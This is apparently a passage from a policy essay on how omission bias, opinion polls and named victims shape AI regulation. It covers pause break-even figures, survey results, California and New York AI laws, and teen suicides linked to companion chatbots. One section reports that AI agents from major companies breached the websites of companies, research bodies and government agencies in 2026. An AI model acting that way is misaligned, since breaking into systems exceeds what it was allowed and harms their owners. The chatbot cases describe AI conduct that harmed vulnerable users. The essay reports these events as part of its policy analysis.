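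People who say that omission bias makes AI policy too cautious usually have in mind laws that ban a technology until a regulator approves it. *Cognitive biases can affect moral intuitions about cognitive enhancement* makes the same assumption about cognitive-enhancing drugs. It suggests, for example, that people may worry about doctors who lose sleep because of the drugs and forget the patients who would benefit from a doctor with better concentration. The assumption is correct for medical AI that needs a regulator's clearance, driverless taxis that need a permit, and Golden Rice in Bangladesh, where the application is still pending.

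But American companies do not need a licence to train a frontier model, so officials with omission bias will be slow to interfere with that training. The drug experiments therefore support the opposite of what many defenders of AI development conclude from them.

Adding omission bias to the break-even formula gives a rough estimate of the size of the effect. In the earlier example of a 10 per cent risk and an AI that would prevent every other death, a year's wait breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.68 percentage points. An official with omission bias might count a death caused by his own act as two deaths, roughly as students did when they tolerated a vaccine half as deadly as the disease.

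| How the official counts a death caused by his own act | A licence is needed: he refuses it if a year's wait cuts the risk by more than | No licence is needed: he orders a one-year pause if it cuts the risk by more than |
|---|---|---|
| The same as a death he allows | 0.68 points | 0.68 points |
| As two deaths | 0.30 points | 1.44 points |
| As never acceptable | 0 points | No cut is enough |

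If a year's delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by half a percentage point, an official who counts deaths caused by his own actions double would refuse a licence under a law that requires approval before release. He would also refuse to order a pause under a law that allows release by default. Whether the system reached the market would depend only on which law applied.

The bias matters less if the benefits of AI are smaller. If AI would prevent only one death in ten, the double-counting official would order a pause for any cut above about 0.14 points, so a cut of half a point would be enough for a pause under either law. In general, counting double changes the decision only when the benefit of waiting is within about a factor of two of the break-even point. People's estimates of the risk from AI differ by much more than that, so most disagreements about a pause probably don't come from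 omission bias. The exceptions are people like the 23 per cent of students who would accept no deaths from a vaccine, whose decision would depend entirely on the law.

The terms of a pause also determine what happens if officials do nothing. Development restarts if the pause has a fixed end date, but otherwise the pause continues until somebody lifts it, and whoever does will be blamed if things go wrong. Omission bias is therefore a further reason to prefer the fixed-period agreements that Bostrom favours.

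Postponing a decision also has opposite effects under the two laws. Tetlock and Boettger's accountable participants put off approving a risky new drug, which kept it off the market. A legislature that refers a proposed AI pause to a committee lets development continue. Fear of the AI companies' complaints would also discourage officials from ordering a pause.

### Preferring things as they are

Not acting usually keeps things as they are, so most experiments can't separate a preference for not acting from a preference for no change. Ritov and Baron separated the two in a 1992 study by describing situations in which things would change unless somebody acted. People preferred to let the change happen, which suggests that they wanted to avoid acting more than they wanted to avoid change. But in their 1994 experiments, Ritov and Baron also found a separate preference for the existing state of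 affairs.

When a drug needs approval, the preferences for inaction and for the status quo both favour refusal, because refusing requires no action and changes nothing. When AI companies need no permission, the two preferences conflict. A person who dislikes acting will let development continue, while a person who dislikes change may want to stop it. The experiments don't show which preference would be stronger. That might depend on whether people see fast AI progress as a change or as normal.

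### Whether the cause matters more than the act

Baron and Ritov later found that omission bias depends mostly on direct causation, which leads to a different prediction. If AI kills people, observers will say that the AI or its maker killed them, but if a patient dies of cancer while a cure is delayed, they will say that cancer killed the patient. They would say this whether or not the law required a licence, so the bias would favour caution under either law.

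Ritov and Baron's second experiment also described a vaccine with no side effects that sometimes fails, so that the disease still kills some vaccinated children. For their own child, students tolerated 7.1 deaths in 10,000 from vaccine failure, against 5.5 from side effects. Parents who share that attitude might be more forgiving of an AI program that misses a tumour than of one that orders a fatal dose. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that people and language models share a bias towards blaming driverless cars, which suggests that harm done by a machine attracts extra attention.

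Direct causation affects companies more than officials, because a company that launches a dangerous system causes the harm itself, while the official who allowed it is one step removed. The law makes a similar distinction. In 1987 Lederle, the only American maker of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus, set aside 70 per cent of the vaccine's price for injury claims. Researchers then thought that about one dose in 310,000 caused permanent brain damage, though later research has cast doubt on that figure. A company that had stopped making the vaccine would have owed nothing to the children who caught whooping cough.

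AI companies face the same one-sided liability. They can be sued if a medical model harms a patient, but not for failing to build one. This should make them careful with products whose harms lead to lawsuits.

### People who are responsible for others

The bias may also reverse. Ritov and Baron mention that people in positions of responsibility sometimes prefer harmful acts to harmful omissions, citing a 1989 study they did with Hodes on compensation for misfortune. This makes sense, because a lifeguard who watches somebody drown has failed in a duty that a stranger on the beach may not have. A regulator whose job is to protect the public from AI might likewise feel guiltier about allowing a disaster than about ordering a needless pause.

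The evidence for a reversal is thin. Spranca, Minsk and Baron asked people to choose between a treatment with a 15 per cent chance of causing death and a disease with a 20 per cent chance. In 13 per cent of cases, people refused the treatment because they did not want to be responsible for deaths. They did so about equally often whether they imagined themselves as the patient, a doctor or a public health official. In their meta-analysis, Yeung and colleagues found some indication that a person's role matters, but only after they compensated for the small number of studies.

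FDA reviewers are responsible for the public's health, yet their critics accuse them of omission bias. They may feel responsible mainly for the drugs they approve, since those are the decisions Congress questions them about. An AI regulator might feel the same about the systems it licenses. If it couldn't license systems and could only order companies to stop, people would be more likely to blame it for the disasters it failed to prevent.

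## What the public and lawmakers have responded to in AI

Since 2025, pollsters have often asked Americans whether they would accept slower progress in AI in return for more safety, and large majorities have said yes. Pollsters usually describe the downside as lost innovation or lost ground to China, and rarely mention people who would die because a treatment came late.

### What pollsters asked

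*Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*, by Vigers and Lall, reports a Gallup survey from the spring of 2025. Eighty per cent of American adults wanted the government to keep its safety and data-protection rules for AI "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly", while nine per cent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. Gallup's partner, the Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious reason to want this result, since Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, founded it to help the United States compete with China in technology.

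In 2024, TIME described the AI Policy Institute as a nonprofit that advocates a more cautious path. The institute surveyed likely voters from opt-in online panels in June 2026 and published the questions in *AI Toplines* (2026). One question mentioned the worry that rules could "create red tape and slow American innovation", then offered a choice between light oversight and a formal safety review. Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) reports a similar choice, between companies creating AI slowly and getting it right the first time and creating it quickly but with mistakes. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, in *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), asked whether AI programs that make important decisions about people should have to pass tests before anyone uses them.

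| Poll | When, and who answered | Price of caution in the question or the arguments before it | For caution | For speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vigers and Lall | Spring 2025, US adults | Slower development of AI | 80% | 9% |
| Axios | 2025, Americans | Delayed breakthroughs | 77% | 23% |
| Program for Public Consultation | July–August 2025, 1,202 adults | Slower innovation, higher prices, lost benefits | 79% | 20% |
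| AI Policy Institute | June 2026, 1,007 likely voters | Red tape and slower innovation | 68% | 20% |

In *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), the AI Policy Institute says that most of its policy questions pair each option with its strongest objection. The report's introduction mentions the argument that early rules would mean losing gains in drug discovery, but the question about safety review omits it. People who believe that delaying AI causes deaths would say that the question therefore omits the strongest objection.

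The same question compares safety review to the review of new drugs, as does the Maryland survey, and both present drug approval as a model to copy. Critics of the FDA cite drug approval as a warning, but a respondent who has never heard of the streptokinase delay has no reason to think of it that way.

### Polls that mention cures

The Maryland survey came closest to describing what people might lose through a delay. Participants were first told that AI might create life-saving drugs, detect tumours earlier than doctors can, and reduce deaths on the roads. They then judged five arguments for testing and five against. Between 77 and 84 per cent found each argument for testing convincing, and between 59 and 69 per cent found each argument against it convincing, so many people must have found merit in both sides. None of the arguments against testing included the claim that anybody would die.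 The testing proposal covered programs that decide on matters such as loans, jobs and medical insurance, and would not have slowed the search for new drugs much.

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults in September and October 2025. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), 83 per cent thought curing diseases was a good reason to develop AI that performs as well as human experts. But according to the institute's report, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), 64 per cent supported an immediate pause in advanced AI until it is proven safe, so at least 47 per cent held both views.

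People who knew more about what AI can do were more likely to value it for curing diseases, but they were also more cautious about building it. Of those who scored highest on a quiz, 91 per cent thought curing diseases was a good reason to build expert-level AI, against 68 per cent of the lowest scorers. But 71 per cent of the highest scorers wanted to ban such AI or wait until it was safe, against 45 per cent of the lowest. A smaller majority, 58 per cent, thought ending disease, ageing and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 22 per cent thought it a bad one, so about a fifth of the public apparently doesn't want the benefit on which Bostrom's 1,400-year life expectancy depends.

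Other surveys suggest that people have cures in mind. Anthropic (2026) surveyed nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, and 48 per cent put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a survey of 2,051 adults in September 2026, reports that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, partly because they expect medical breakthroughs from it. The public is therefore aware of the benefits, but hoping for a cure doesn't mean accepting that a number of patients should die waiting for it, and no pollster seems to have asked whether people accept that.

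### The missing experiment

Survey answers depend heavily on wording. In one AI Policy Institute survey, support for government oversight ranged from 59 to 78 per cent, depending on the question. In 2024, America's New Majority Project asked people about AI policy, reminded them that China might come to lead the world in AI, and asked again. The share who wanted policies for developing AI as quickly as possible rose from 19 to 33 per cent, although half still wanted limits. Perhaps a reminder about patients would have a similar effect. But everyone in that survey read the same reminder, and people who have just read an argument may guess what answer the pollster wants. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports that most of 2,702 registered voters still chose stricter rules when reminded about China.

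There seems to be no published survey experiment on whether telling people how many might die because of an AI delay changes their answers. A good one would randomly assign people to four versions of the same question. The first group would read Gallup's wording alone, the second would also read an estimate of the deaths from a two-year delay, the third would also read an estimate of how much the delay would lower the risk of catastrophe, and the fourth would also read both estimates.

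The experiment should also vary the size of the estimates, for instance by telling some people that the delay would cause 120,000 deaths and others that it would cause 12 million. People who weigh the number of lives should demand a much larger fall in risk when given the higher figure. If both groups give the same answer, they are responding to the mention of deaths and ignoring the number, as donors did when they offered no more for eight children than for one. Some versions could also describe a particular patient. Others could say that the AI needs a licence, since omission bias may make people favour whatever happens if officials do nothing.

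Such an experiment would not be expensive. It would need about 150 people in each group to detect a change of 14 percentage points, like the one after the reminder about China, and about 1,500 in each group to detect a change of five points. It would measure how people answer after reading a few sentences, and a real campaign, in which opponents answer back, might have a different effect.

### Teenagers who died after talking to chatbots

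Lawmakers have responded most specifically to deaths that parents attributed to chatbots. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in October 2024. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025. His parents found long conversations with ChatGPT about suicide on his phone and sued OpenAI that August. OpenAI denied responsibility for his death.

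In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, ordered seven companies to explain how they protect children who use chatbots as companions. Five days later Raine's father and Garcia testified to a Senate subcommittee. On 13 October, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed SB 243, which requires operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and to remind children regularly that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue. A similar New York law, passed in the spring, took effect in November. That month Character.AI stopped open-ended conversations for users under 18, and in January 2026 it and Google, another defendant, agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families.

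Newsom signed SB 243 less than a year after Garcia filed her lawsuit, but the named victims' supporters did not get everything they wanted. The same day, he vetoed AB 1064, a stricter bill that would have kept many companion chatbots away from children, because he feared it would amount to a ban on minors using them. Some children's organisations had also withdrawn their support for SB 243 because late amendments weakened it.

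It is hard to credit the response to these cases solely to the victims being identifiable. The conversations left a written record, so parents could connect the deaths with a product, and they had someone to sue. When an official delays a medicine, the patient's family has no such record. The victims were also children, and legislators had already spent years arguing about what social media does to children.

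Rules that restrict chatbots could also harm people by cutting them off from help, and lawmakers might not notice, because a teenager whom a chatbot persuaded to call a crisis line is unlikely to testify to the Senate. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, or more than a million people a week, have conversations that show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Some of them may get help from the chatbot that they wouldn't have sought elsewhere, and others may be harmed, but nobody has good estimates of either number.

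### Laws against disasters that have not happened

SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, was meant to protect people who could not be identified in advance. It would have required companies that spend more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or enormous damage. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but objected that the bill singled out models by their size and cost, regardless of how people used them.

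Salib (2025), in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, complains that experts who fear AI disasters keep opposing bills meant to prevent them. His examples include Kevin Frazier, who later blamed road deaths on inaction over driverless cars. As Salib summarises them, Frazier's objections to New York's RAISE Act were that the penalties might be the wrong size, the attorney general would lack resources, some terms were vague, and there might be too few auditors. None concerned patients. Salib answers that these objections apply to almost any law, and that companies would choose how to reduce the risk with the least harm to innovation, so if he is right, such laws would delay few cures.

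Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53. It requires the largest AI developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks and report serious safety incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. It lacks SB 1047's general duty of care. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law. The version Salib discussed had penalties of $10 million to $30 million, but the final law caps them at $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. It takes effect in January 2027.

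| Measure | Deaths that people had linked to the harm | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California | None | Newsom vetoed it, September 2024 |
| SB 53, California | None | Newsom signed a milder version, September 2025 |
| SB 243, California | Named teenagers | Newsom signed it, October 2025 |
| AB 1064, California | Named teenagers | Newsom vetoed it, October 2025 |
| RAISE Act, New York | None | Hochul signed a milder version, December 2025 |

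Lawmakers passed SB 53 and the RAISE Act without named victims, and SB 53 became law two weeks before SB 243, which had them. Named victims may still have affected what the laws contain, because the families of teenagers can sue under SB 243, while only the state's attorney general can enforce SB 53's safety rules. But companies also lobbied differently against the two sets of bills, and a liability rule for catastrophes threatens AI companies far more than a warning to teenagers does. There are only five cases, and Newsom decided four of them, so nobody can separate the effect of a named victim from the effects of lobbying, the cost of the rule and one governor's judgement.

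The campaigns to prevent AI catastrophe and to protect children from chatbots have also helped each other. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on most state AI laws, which would probably have blocked laws on both catastrophes and chatbots. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1, after Senator Marsha Blackburn, among others, argued that it would leave children unprotected. In March 2026, Florida's governor told state agencies to work with the Future of Life Institute, a group best known for warning about human extinction, on a form for reporting harm from companion chatbots. By then the institute was also helping individual children's families.

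### After the break-ins of 2026

The break-ins by AI agents in the summer of 2026 were accidents with no identified deaths. *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* (Pointer, 2026) reports that agents from major companies had breached the websites of private companies, research institutions and several government agencies. OpenAI cancelled the October release of its newest model over safety concerns. Large AI companies signed a voluntary accord with the White House that calls for internal and external reviews. Members of both parties in Congress proposed binding rules, but none was likely to advance soon because Congress was in recess before the November elections.

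President Trump, who had called warnings about AI a "hoax", described the accord as a constitution with which the companies would police themselves, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. California acted much faster in 2023, when it suspended Cruise three weeks after one of its taxis dragged a woman. The state could do this because Cruise needed a permit to operate. AI companies need no permit to train a model, so Congress would first have to create a similar power.

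It is too early to conclude that Congress ignored the break-ins because nobody died. Three months after Garcia's lawsuit, California had only just introduced the bill that became SB 243. A fair comparison has to wait until the summer of 2027.

The break-ins don't seem to have changed many people's minds about the speed of AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that in February 2026, 63 per cent of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found 64 and 8 per cent in late September. The surveys had 5,119 and 2,140 respondents, and neither had a sponsor in the AI industry. The comparison isn't exact, because 16 per cent of Pew's respondents said they weren't sure and almost none of AP-NORC's did. That difference could hide a rise of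 a few points, but a sudden wave of fear like the one after Love Canal should have been visible.

People seem to find hacking by AI easier to believe in than extinction. In the October 2026 poll that The Pulse of NH describes, 73 per cent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computers, and 33 per cent saw a high risk of human extinction. The salience argument predicts this gap, but a sensible person would also answer this way, since AI agents had already hacked computers. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a poll of 3,008 registered voters that ended in early June, before the break-ins, in which 27 per cent thought AI was likely to cause human extinction. Only 6 per cent counted AI among their two most important issues. "Don't care" is too strong, because a voter who puts health care and prices first may still care about AI. But a politician who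 wants those votes has little reason to talk about extinction first.

Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, was one of the people interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). He brought up *The Terminator*, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said people relate to it. But his main worry was that driverless trucks would take his job.

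### Patients as victims of slow AI

Defenders of faster AI have also named patients, but mostly ones whom AI helped. Joseph Coates, a man in Washington state with a rare blood disorder, was close to death when his doctors tried a combination of existing drugs that an AI model had suggested. He recovered, and his story became widely known in 2025. His case supports using AI in medicine, but it isn't an example of harm from delay, because nobody had delayed the model.

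There doesn't seem to be a well-known campaign about a patient who died because a rule or a pause held back an AI system, though a local campaign or a patient group's letter to a regulator could easily have escaped wider notice. The death of Amodei's father comes close, but Amodei doesn't blame a regulator for it.

If deaths from delayed AI do move the public or lawmakers, they will most likely be deaths that involve an AI tool that already works but that some rule keeps out of a hospital. AIDS patients in the 1980s could name a drug and the agency holding it up, but a patient with pancreatic cancer today can't name the AI model that would have found her cure, and her relatives could not honestly tell a Senate subcommittee that a pause in AI training killed her.
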